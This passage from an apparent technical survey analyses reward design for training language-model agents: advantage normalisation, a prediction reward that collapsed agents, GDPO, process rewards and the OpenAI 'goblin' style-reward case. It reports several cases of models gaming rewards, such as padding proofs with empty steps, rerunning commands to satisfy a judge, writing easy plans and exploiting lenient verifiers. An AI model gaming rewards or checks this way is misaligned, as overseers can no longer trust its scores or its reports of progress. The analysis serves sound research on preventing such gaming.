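| Step from attempt | $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Advantage at either weight |
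|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | +0.45 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.002 | −0.45 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.06 | −0.006 | −1.34 |

The standard deviation is 0.0447 at the larger weight and 0.00447 at the smaller one. Making the rewards ten times smaller also makes the divisor ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. In general, if $s_i$ is the change in score, $\bar s$ its mean and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation,

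$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and Wang's software sets it to 0.000001. In this example, $\epsilon$ would halve the advantages only if $\lambda$ fell to about 0.000002.

If attempt D had succeeded and its step had received the reward of 10, the advantages at $\lambda = 0.1$ would be −0.57, −0.58, −0.59 and +1.73. The prediction term would change them by only about 0.01. It therefore has little effect unless every attempt in the group fails, in which case it determines the whole update.

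Each of Wang's groups contained every step of four attempts, up to 200 steps in all. An advantage can't exceed 1.73 in a group of four numbers, but it can reach about 14 in a group of 200. In groups where all four attempts failed, Wang measured advantages of about 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Perfect predictions and no successes

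Wang trained Qwen3 language models of three sizes with and without the prediction reward, then tested each on 140 household tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Success without the reward (%) | Success with it (%) | Training step at which success first reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9 | 0.0 | 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 | 0.7 | 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0 | 0.0 | 65 |

All three ended with a prediction accuracy of 1 and used all 50 steps in every attempt. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter model also ended at zero. Wang compared the smallest collapsed agent with a healthy one over 12 attempts each. The collapsed agent had found a dark room like the one Schmidhuber described. It visited 1.25 locations per attempt instead of 4.6 and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent.

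The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that stays in familiar places succeeds less often. Every attempt then fails in more groups, and the prediction reward has more influence on training. Wang recorded the share of such groups in two runs, and it rose to 100% in both. Once every prediction is correct, the prediction scores no longer differ either, so neither reward trains the agent.

Early results can hide the problem. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached 34.4% in a small validation test at step 25, before it declined. Wang proposes an alarm that goes off when the policy's choices have become less varied, its prediction accuracy is at least 0.95 and its attempts last at least 95% of the limit. On runs not used to set these thresholds, the alarm went off 13 to 73 steps before all three collapses and gave one false alarm among the 11 runs that did not collapse.

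The reward also failed in WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. Success fell from 60.0% to 0.5% with 1,000 products and from 28.5% to 0.5% with 1.18 million. WebShop gives partial credit, so task rewards within a group are rarely identical. Wang attributes the drops to rewards that were still close enough together for the prediction term to dominate.

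### Removing one part at a time

Since the weight $\lambda$ cancels, reducing it should not help. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. The agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and if that penalty had dominated the groups, changing $\lambda$ would not have mattered either. But the runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and did not collapse, which suggests that the prediction reward was responsible.

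Wang then changed other parts of the method. These are the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on household tasks, each averaged over the last six validation tests of a single run.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5 |
| Prediction reward | 1.0 |
| Weight slowly reduced to zero | 0.0 |
| Weight reduced to zero before the decline began | 40.1 |
| Groups that failed throughout left out | 39.6 |
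| No division by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6 |
| Random numbers in place of prediction scores | 23.4 |
| Reward for increases in the score, no penalty for decreases | 28.1 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. In the larger test of 140 tasks, the agent with the reward scored 52.9% and the agent without it 57.9%. The division also has to be removed before the collapse. When Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero for the remaining 50 steps.

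The random numbers varied as much as the prediction scores, but the agent could not learn to raise them. They damaged training without driving the agent into a dark room, so the full collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can exploit. The reward in the last row has the same flaw as the bicycle's, since an agent whose accuracy goes up and down is rewarded for every rise. Wang had predicted that this version would be safe because the rewards would stop once the agent had mastered prediction. Instead, its average accuracy levelled off at 0.92 and the rewards continued.

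Results from other training algorithms point to the same cause. PPO and two methods that do not divide by a group's standard deviation avoided the collapse, while a GRPO variant that compares individual steps but keeps the division collapsed.

This evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. It covers one family of small models, trained for a quarter of the usual budget, and most of the 74 training runs are the only run of their variant. The drop in success rate to zero at three model sizes is far larger than the variation between ordinary runs, whose success rates on the 140 tasks ranged from 40.7% to 48.6%. The differences among the variants that did not collapse are much less certain. Wang registered predictions before the runs finished and reports the ones that failed, including the prediction that the largest model would collapse last.

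### Lessons without content

Wang also used the predictions as an auxiliary task instead of a reward. The agent still learned from the task reward, and a second update trained it to write the correct description of its next observation. The agent earned no reward for predictability, as with the auxiliary tasks of Jaderberg and colleagues.

Wang replaced the descriptions with meaningless text to check whether the descriptions themselves mattered. The table shows success on the 140 tasks for each completed test of the 4-billion-parameter model.

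| Target of the second update | Success in each run (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
| Correct descriptions | 68.6, 57.9, 52.1 |
| Correct descriptions, shuffled between steps | 81.4, 67.9 |
| Unrelated words in the format of a description | 87.1 |
| Random words without the format | 67.9 |
| None, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6 |

The meaningless targets did at least as well as the real ones, so the agent did not benefit from learning how the household responds to its actions. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain either. Wang concludes that the second update acts as a regulariser, steadying training regardless of its content. Researchers therefore need to compare real targets with meaningless ones before claiming that an auxiliary prediction task works by teaching an agent about its environment.

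The gain was inconsistent in other settings. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on correct descriptions fell to zero and the third reached 85.0%. One run on shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%. In the smaller web shop, two runs on correct descriptions scored 63.0% and 46.0%, compared with 60.0% without them.

### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) describes another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. With two answers in a group, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether its total reward is higher by 1 or by 2. With more answers, different combinations of rewards can add up to the same total and receive the same advantage.

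Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_1)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_2)}{\mathrm{std}(r_2)}.$$

It then normalises these sums over the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. In the following group, one answer is correct and two have the required tags.

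| Answer | Correct? | Tags? | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | No | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Q | No | Yes | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| R | No | Yes | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| S | No | No | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats P and Q alike, while GDPO favours P because correct answers are rarer in this group than tags. GDPO would not break the tie in the earlier example of DeepSeek's format reward, where two of the four answers were correct and two had tags. In one of the paper's own examples, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

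They tested GDPO on calling software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 1.7 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 0.6 points higher.

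Removing the division by the standard deviation worked for Wang's agents but failed here. Accuracy was 29.3%, and none of the responses had the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. One possible explanation is that the model learns the format mainly from groups whose answers are equally correct, and that without the division the small differences in format are too weak to train it. The amplification that ruined Wang's agents may be useful when the auxiliary reward is for something the designer really wants.

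### Would this cure the case where every attempt fails?

GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so dividing within a group no longer cancels it. For the four failed steps in the first table, the advantages at $\lambda = 0.1$ become 0.134, 0.045, −0.045 and −0.134. At $\lambda = 0.01$ they are ten times smaller.

Normalising over the batch can undo this. Suppose a batch has eight groups of four, with similar variation in prediction scores. If one group contains a success, the standard deviation over the batch is about $\sqrt{1/8 + 0.01} \approx 0.37$, and the largest advantage among the failed steps becomes 0.134 / 0.37 ≈ 0.37. If every group fails, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the largest advantage is 1.34 again, whatever the weight on the prediction score. GDPO therefore reduces the training signal towards predictability only while some attempts in the batch succeed.

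Separate normalisation also makes the prediction reward stronger in groups that contain a success. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, so a task reward of 10 shrinks the standard deviation of the prediction term to about 0.01. GDPO sets that standard deviation to 0.1 before the batch step.

Wang tested separate normalisation on two runs of the household agent. Neither collapsed, but they scored 27.9% and 32.1% on the 140 tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without a prediction reward. The prediction reward's contribution stayed below 0.1, so this test does not show what happens when normalisation over the batch restores that contribution to its full size.

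A gate would remove the problem more simply, because a group without a success would produce no update from the prediction reward. Wang did not test a gate, but did test leaving out groups in which every attempt failed. This has the same effect on those groups, and the run avoided the collapse. A gate does not help on a task the agent never completes.

### When the easier reward wins

Liu and colleagues found a gate useful in mathematics. They trained three reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, and within about 100 steps a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

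The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Model and length reward | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, any short response | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, any short response | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, any short response | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
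| DeepSeek-R1-7B, correct short responses only | 55.4 (85.6) | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |

When any short response earned the length reward, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered five mathematics tests and three models. Its accuracy was higher in 10 comparisons, lower in four and equal in one, so its accuracy advantage is less consistent than the paper suggests.

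Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the length reward's influence on the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the reward's weight. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They argue that when one reward is much easier than another, a model may optimize for the easier one regardless of how the rewards are weighted.

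Giving the length reward only for correct responses worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's accuracy before training, although more responses exceeded the limit. Changing the weight of this reward also had a more predictable effect on length.

The programming experiments used this gate and a reward for the share of tests passed. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly the same pass rates, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four benchmarks.

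### Small bonuses in unanimous groups

When every answer in a group passes the gate, the weight still cancels, as in Leng and colleagues' example of eight correct answers. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) analyses this case for a model that trains on 30 competition problems without seeing the correct answers. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and the most common answer counts as correct. A response earns 1 if it agrees with that answer and −1 if it does not. Agreeing responses also receive $\lambda b_i$, where $b_i$ compares a feature of the response with the group's average and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this term stays between −0.05 and 0.05, so a response that agrees always earns more than one that does not.

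In a group where half the responses agree, the term changes the advantages by at most about 0.05. If all eight agree, the advantages are

$$A_i = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda},$$

where $\bar b$ and $s_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of $b$ in the group. Here $\epsilon/\lambda$ is only 0.00001, so the weight has almost no effect and the advantages have a standard deviation of about 1. A limit on the size of an auxiliary reward therefore preserves the ranking of right and wrong answers but does not limit its influence on training. The eight responses may also agree on a wrong answer.

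The amplification has a purpose here, because it lets the feature separate answers that earn the same task reward. The main feature favoured responses in which the model's uncertainty about the next token varied widely overall but changed smoothly. On three tests outside the training problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this feature scored on average 1.22 points higher than with training on agreement alone (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 2.85), and 1.23 points higher than with random scores in place of the feature (−0.06 to 2.54). Both intervals include zero, so either gain could be due to chance.

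Gwak and Ritter found a clearer gain when they avoided group normalisation. They fine-tuned the model on responses known to be correct and gave more weight to those that scored well on the feature. This raised the model's average score over four tests by 1.93 points compared with equal weights, with an interval from 0.44 to 3.44. However, a language-model judge rated the reasoning in responses that scored well on the feature slightly below that of correct responses chosen at random, so the feature may help training without identifying better reasoning.

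### Letting correctness set the direction

In a unanimous group, about half of the correct answers receive negative advantages, so training makes them less likely. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, prevent this for a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They rescale each proof's auxiliary score within its group to a number $\hat S_i$ from 0 to 1, and set

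$$A_i = \begin{cases} \hat S_i & \text{if the proof is correct,} \\ -(1 - \hat S_i) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Training makes correct proofs more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and the auxiliary score determines by how much. This rule applies to problems with a low success rate. Once the rate passes a threshold, training uses ordinary GRPO.

A model trained this way, with auxiliary rewards for short proofs and little repetition, solved 31 of 644 problems from a university competition, averaged over ten runs. GRPO solved 24 with the same rewards and 27 with correctness alone. The average response was about 5% shorter than with correctness alone. The training data differed because each method used the proportion of hard problems that suited it best.

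Contrary to Yan and colleagues' claim, the rule does not guarantee that every correct proof benefits. A correct proof with the lowest auxiliary score in its group gets an advantage of 0, even if it is the only correct one. On a hard problem, the first correct proof may be long and clumsy, and the model would then learn nothing from it.

The rule also would not stop the agent in Wang's experiment from drifting towards situations it can predict. The advantages for the four failed steps would be 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1 for either value of $\lambda$, because rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 cancels $\lambda$ just as dividing by the standard deviation does. Training would therefore make the least predictable step less likely and leave the most predictable one alone.

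## Rewarding the steps and tool calls of an agent

A language-model agent that repairs software may read files, edit code and run tests for a hundred steps before anyone knows whether the repair works. GRPO then gives every step the same advantage, so training reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt and discourages a correct diagnosis in a failed one. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add that GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, even when the agent is already close to success or can no longer succeed.

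A reward for the outcome also leaves the steps that led to it unchecked. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that this encourages models to guess, invent their reasoning or misuse tools. Designers therefore add process rewards, which score individual steps.

### Where step scores come from

Rules are the simplest source of step rewards. A program can count tool calls, compare a search query with earlier ones or detect a command in the wrong format. A second source is a process reward model, a neural network that predicts whether a step is correct. People or language models label the steps of example solutions, and the network learns to score correct steps near 1 and incorrect ones near 0. A third source is a language-model judge, which reads a step and decides whether it meets a written criterion. A judge can assess properties that no rule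 captures, such as whether a code change addresses the cause of a bug, but an agent may learn to mislead it.

Tan and colleagues use the agent's own model to assign credit to its actions. After a successful attempt, they show the model the outcome and calculate the probability it then gives each action it took. In principle, an action deserves more credit if knowing the outcome makes it more probable, so its credit should depend on this probability divided by the action's probability without the outcome. They approximate the probability without the outcome by averaging the probabilities with it over all actions in the attempt.

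This approximation can rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model knows the outcome, while a decisive one rises from 0.1 to 0.5 once it does. The true ratios are 1 and 5. If these are the only two actions, their average probability given the outcome is 0.7, so the estimated ratios are 1.29 and 0.71, and the routine action ranks higher. Tan and colleagues limit the harm by removing negative corrections from successful attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method achieved a success rate of 91.4% on the household tasks of ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% in WebShop, compared with 66.1%. The method multiplies each ratio by the final reward, which therefore acts as a gate, so there is no signal when every attempt earns 0.

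Process rewards do not always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried scores from a language-model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, and from the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes. A plausible score for linear algebra also differed greatly from one for logical inference, so the same score could not be used for both.

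### Why a sum pays for padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added step scores to the task reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics. If step $k$ has the score $s_k$, a solution with $K$ steps earns

$$\text{Correct} + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k,$$

where Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are never negative, so every extra step increases the total. With $\alpha = 1$, five pointless steps that score 0.2 each are worth as much as the right answer.

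The model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and later wrote steps that were just an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). The solution earned 146.42 in total, which takes more than 146 steps if each earns at most 1. The process reward model correctly gave the last steps low scores, but they still added to the total. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would not have solved the problem, because "Understand pattern" would still have earned 0.48.

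The resulting model was less accurate than one trained on correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues also tried a network that predicts whether the whole solution is right, but it made almost no difference, probably because the true answer was already available during training.

They then padded correct solutions by hand to see which reward rules would score the padded versions higher. Nonsense steps at the end and repeated steps in the middle both raised the summed score far above the original's. A length penalty did not prevent this. Repeating the last sentence enough times also raised the score under a rule that normalised the reward by length.

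### Clipping, differencing and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive that remains:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

Good steps earn nothing and poor steps lose reward, so the total can never exceed zero. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one and gives the last step no process reward:

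$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} = s_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0.$$

The rewards remaining from any step $k$ before the last add up to $s_k$, however many steps follow. This resembles a potential-based reward with the sign reversed, but it lacks the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Each step before the last is rewarded for its own score, while the last earns only the task reward, so training still slightly favours writing another step over finishing, though this advantage does not grow with the number of steps.

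*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the lowest score from the current step onwards:

$$G_t = \min(s_t, s_{t+1}, \dots, s_n).$$

The table compares the rules on a solution whose three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. It gives the process reward from the first step onwards, before and after adding four steps in front of the last one. Clip uses a threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | Original solution | Four meaningless steps added, scoring 0.2 | Four empty but correct steps added, scoring 0.95 |
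|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.77 | 3.57 | 6.57 |
| Clip | 0.00 | −2.80 | 0.00 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

All three repairs stop rewarding padding, but none penalises steps that are correct but useless. Clip and the minimum also make long solutions riskier when the scores contain errors. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good steps, a sound five-step solution has a 23% chance of at least one such error, and a ten-step solution has a 40% chance. Under the minimum, a single error of this kind determines the reward for every step up to that point.

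Gao and colleagues report that Clip and Delta consistently stabilised training for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. *Stop Summation* gives an example from training in which summing the scores made "thinking" steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely, until the model wrote only thinking steps and never solved the problem. Using the minimum score instead made every step of a flawed solution less likely, with the largest decrease for the first incorrect step.

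### Bonuses for good habits

For agents that use tools, designers may want to reward habits such as checking an answer before submitting it. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove that such a bonus can change which policy is best. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time if it submits directly but 88% if it checks first, because checking uses part of its budget. With a bonus of 0.05 for checking, checking first earns 0.93 and submitting directly earns 0.90, so the policy that succeeds less often earns more. The proof shows only that such cases exist. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, as Ng and colleagues had shown.

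Yi and Song instead train on the final score alone. They leave the language model unchanged and train a controller to choose its next operation, such as retrieving information, checking or submitting. The controller learns from recorded attempts, each weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the attempt's score minus the average for the same task and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. It therefore learns to check more often if checking is more common in heavily weighted attempts.

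The controller raised scores over the original system by 18.2 percentage points on customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. Each test used only 20 held-out tasks, and the same procedure supplied both the test scores and the training rewards. Yi and Song compared the controller with imitation and compulsory checking, but not with a bonus for checking, so the experiments do not show how often such a bonus does harm.

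### A search agent with and without behavioural rewards

Leaving out rewards for behaviour can also cause problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The book, which is the source of the smooth gate $F_1 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)$, is self-published, and its evidence comes from one author's runs on small models.

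The agent's reward has five terms. Two are positive, one for a correct answer and one for an answer whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The other three penalise the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Verma tried several ways of combining the five terms.

| Reward | What Verma reports |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | Excessive searching, then collapse; stopped at about step 600 |
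| Plain sum of all terms | Training continued, but with worse results |
| Gate with a fixed weight | The worst of the variants |
| Gate that opens as the answer improves | The best results |
| Each reward normalised separately (GDPO) | A chapter titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed" |

If the fixed gate has the same value for right and wrong answers, the reward is a plain sum with different weights. Its poor result would then be better evidence about those weights than about gating.

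The clearest sign of gaming comes from an earlier run with the plain sum. Accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% around step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. By then, about 88% of answers were grounded in the retrieved text and the agent made only about one search per question. This fits a reward that favours grounding and penalises tool calls whether or not the answer is right. At step 1,302, the agent's responses reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

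With correctness as the only reward, the agent made many nearly identical searches that did not improve its answers. Verma concludes that the penalty on tool calls is needed to prevent this, but that run left out all four behavioural terms, not just that penalty. The run that removed only the penalty on tool calls stopped at about step 250, too early to draw a conclusion. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at step 618, and the one without the penalty for repeated searches had not started.

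The evaluations are also uncertain. Verma first compared versions on about 36 questions per dataset, where the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset scored the same agent at 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. In a comparison on six datasets, the gated agent averaged 28.2%, while a published 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 33.9%. The gated agent did better on two of the six.

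### Workflow stages and ritual commands

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on the whole task, each stage of its plan and each tool call. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. For a software bug, the stages might be to explore the code, reproduce the bug, fix it, verify the fix and submit the change. Another language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and attaches conditions to each stage. The conditions combine predicates, which are simple true-or-false statements about the agent's behaviour. For example, the stage for reproducing the bug requires a script that captures the reported failure.

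After the attempt, a language model assigns each step to a stage. Programs check the predicates they can, and a language-model judge decides the rest. The stage reward $\beta$ is 1 if the stage's final conditions hold and −1 otherwise.

The judge makes this reward vulnerable to empty rituals. If a condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, an agent can simply run the same test command several times. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward $\gamma$ for each step, which is −1 if the step breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The rules cover:

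- a third consecutive run of the same command
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps without any action, except the last
- running a command again within a stage when nothing has changed

Since $\gamma$ is never positive, an agent cannot collect reward by performing extra steps that satisfy the rules.

The value of $\alpha$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and −1 if it fails. An ordinary step receives a reward of $\alpha + 0.5\beta$ in a successful attempt and $\alpha + 0.2\beta$ in a failed one. A step that breaks a rule receives that amount or −1, whichever is lower.

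| Attempt | Stage conditions met? | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Success | No | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failure | Yes | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failure | No | −1.2 | −1.2 |

These rewards apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, because the outcome then provides a weaker signal. Otherwise every step earns $\alpha$. Training compares steps within the same stage across attempts, so it does not compare reading a file with testing a fix.

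The weight of 0.2 is meant to limit gaming, but it cancels out when every attempt fails, as the weight on the prediction reward did for the household agent. If half the steps in a stage earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2, their standard deviation is 0.2 and their advantages are +1 and −1. A rule-breaking step in a completed stage then has an advantage of about 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. In an unfinished stage, such a step has no lower an advantage than the steps around it. The checks are much stronger when most attempts succeed.

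Wang and colleagues trained two models and tested them on 500 real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) and on two versions of a set of 89 command-line tasks (TerminalBench). These are the percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | 9B model, before | After | 27B model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.0 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
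| TerminalBench 2.1 | 16.1 | 29.5 | 69.6 | 77.3 |

These gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. A shorter experiment on software tasks compared training with all three rewards to training with the outcome reward alone. Over 30 training steps, the smaller model rose to 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified with all three rewards. With the outcome reward alone, it improved for 15 steps but was back near its starting level by step 20.

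Without the checks on tool calls, the model reached only 49.4%. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with the checks. The stage rewards still seem to have helped, since 49.4% is above the starting score, but the agent spent part of its effort on needless tool calls. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs for this comparison.

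Lean only checks how the conditions fit together. Language models write the conditions, divide each attempt into stages and make many of the judgements. In a review of 1,200 attempts, another language model found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments of steps to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The authors checked 180 of its verdicts and disagreed with one.

In one task, the agent had to write text-replacement rules that produce every legal chess move from a position. Four versions of the larger model, from successive points in training, met the conditions of 2 of 8 stages, 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and 5 of 5, respectively. Only the last version solved the task, so the stage rewards recorded progress that the outcome reward could not. But the third version received full credit for its rules on moves even though they allowed castling out of check, because its plan had not mentioned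 that restriction. An agent could exploit this by writing plans that are easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues reduce the incentive to do so by training the planning steps on the outcome reward alone.

### Training with an exact check on reasons

A judge's error rate does not show which errors an agent will learn to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task whose process reward a program can calculate exactly. A model explains why an access policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. This gives 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

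The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites. Suppose a request is blocked because it sends secret data to an outside address. An explanation that cites just those two features scores 1. One that cites eight features, including those two, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4. A weaker check that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient gives both explanations full marks.

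Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several flawed versions. They scored every model with the exact reward on policies not seen in training, and the starting score was 0.731. Selection error is the probability that a reward ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half an error. They measured it before training for every reward in the table except the judge, whose figure comes from a later check on the training policies.

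| Training reward | Selection error | Exact score after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

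The exact reward clearly improved the explanations. When the reward was sufficiency, the model learned to pad its explanations. Over training, the number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In the first of these runs, the final model scored 0.940 on the sufficiency check but 0.667 on the exact score. Rewarding only the decision taught the model almost nothing, because every answer in a group was usually correct.

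The judge did no measurable harm in its single run. It tended to score explanations slightly too low but mostly ranked them correctly. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates, rewards that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a reward that is too high gives the model something to exploit, while one that is too low mostly wastes good examples.

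They repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with different software, models and settings. The exact score was below the matching control's in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 originally, and none of the possible causes they tested accounted for the difference. These results all come from short explanations by small models, so they do not show how large the effect would be for an agent on a long task.

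A test on real access policies revealed a weakness in the exact reward's formula. The model that had learned to pad cited almost every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its combined score was 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error, but on these policies precision stayed high even when a model cited nearly every feature, so the formula barely penalised padding.

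## A style reward that filled ChatGPT with goblins

Arunkumar and colleagues could compare each flawed reward with an exact one. No program can calculate exactly how playful a piece of writing is, so a developer who wants a playful chatbot has to rely on human or automated judgements of its responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a reward based on such judgements that led ChatGPT to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

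ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and "Nerdy" used to be one of the options. Its system prompt contained instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. During reinforcement learning, responses written under this prompt could earn a reward for fitting the personality.

This reward was based on a judgment of the text's style, unlike the length and format terms in reasoning models' rewards, which are hand-written counts. Nobody wrote a rule about goblins, but OpenAI later found that the reward gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures. OpenAI does not explain why, or what produced the scores. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI's report does not mention any.

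### Tracing the habit to a reward

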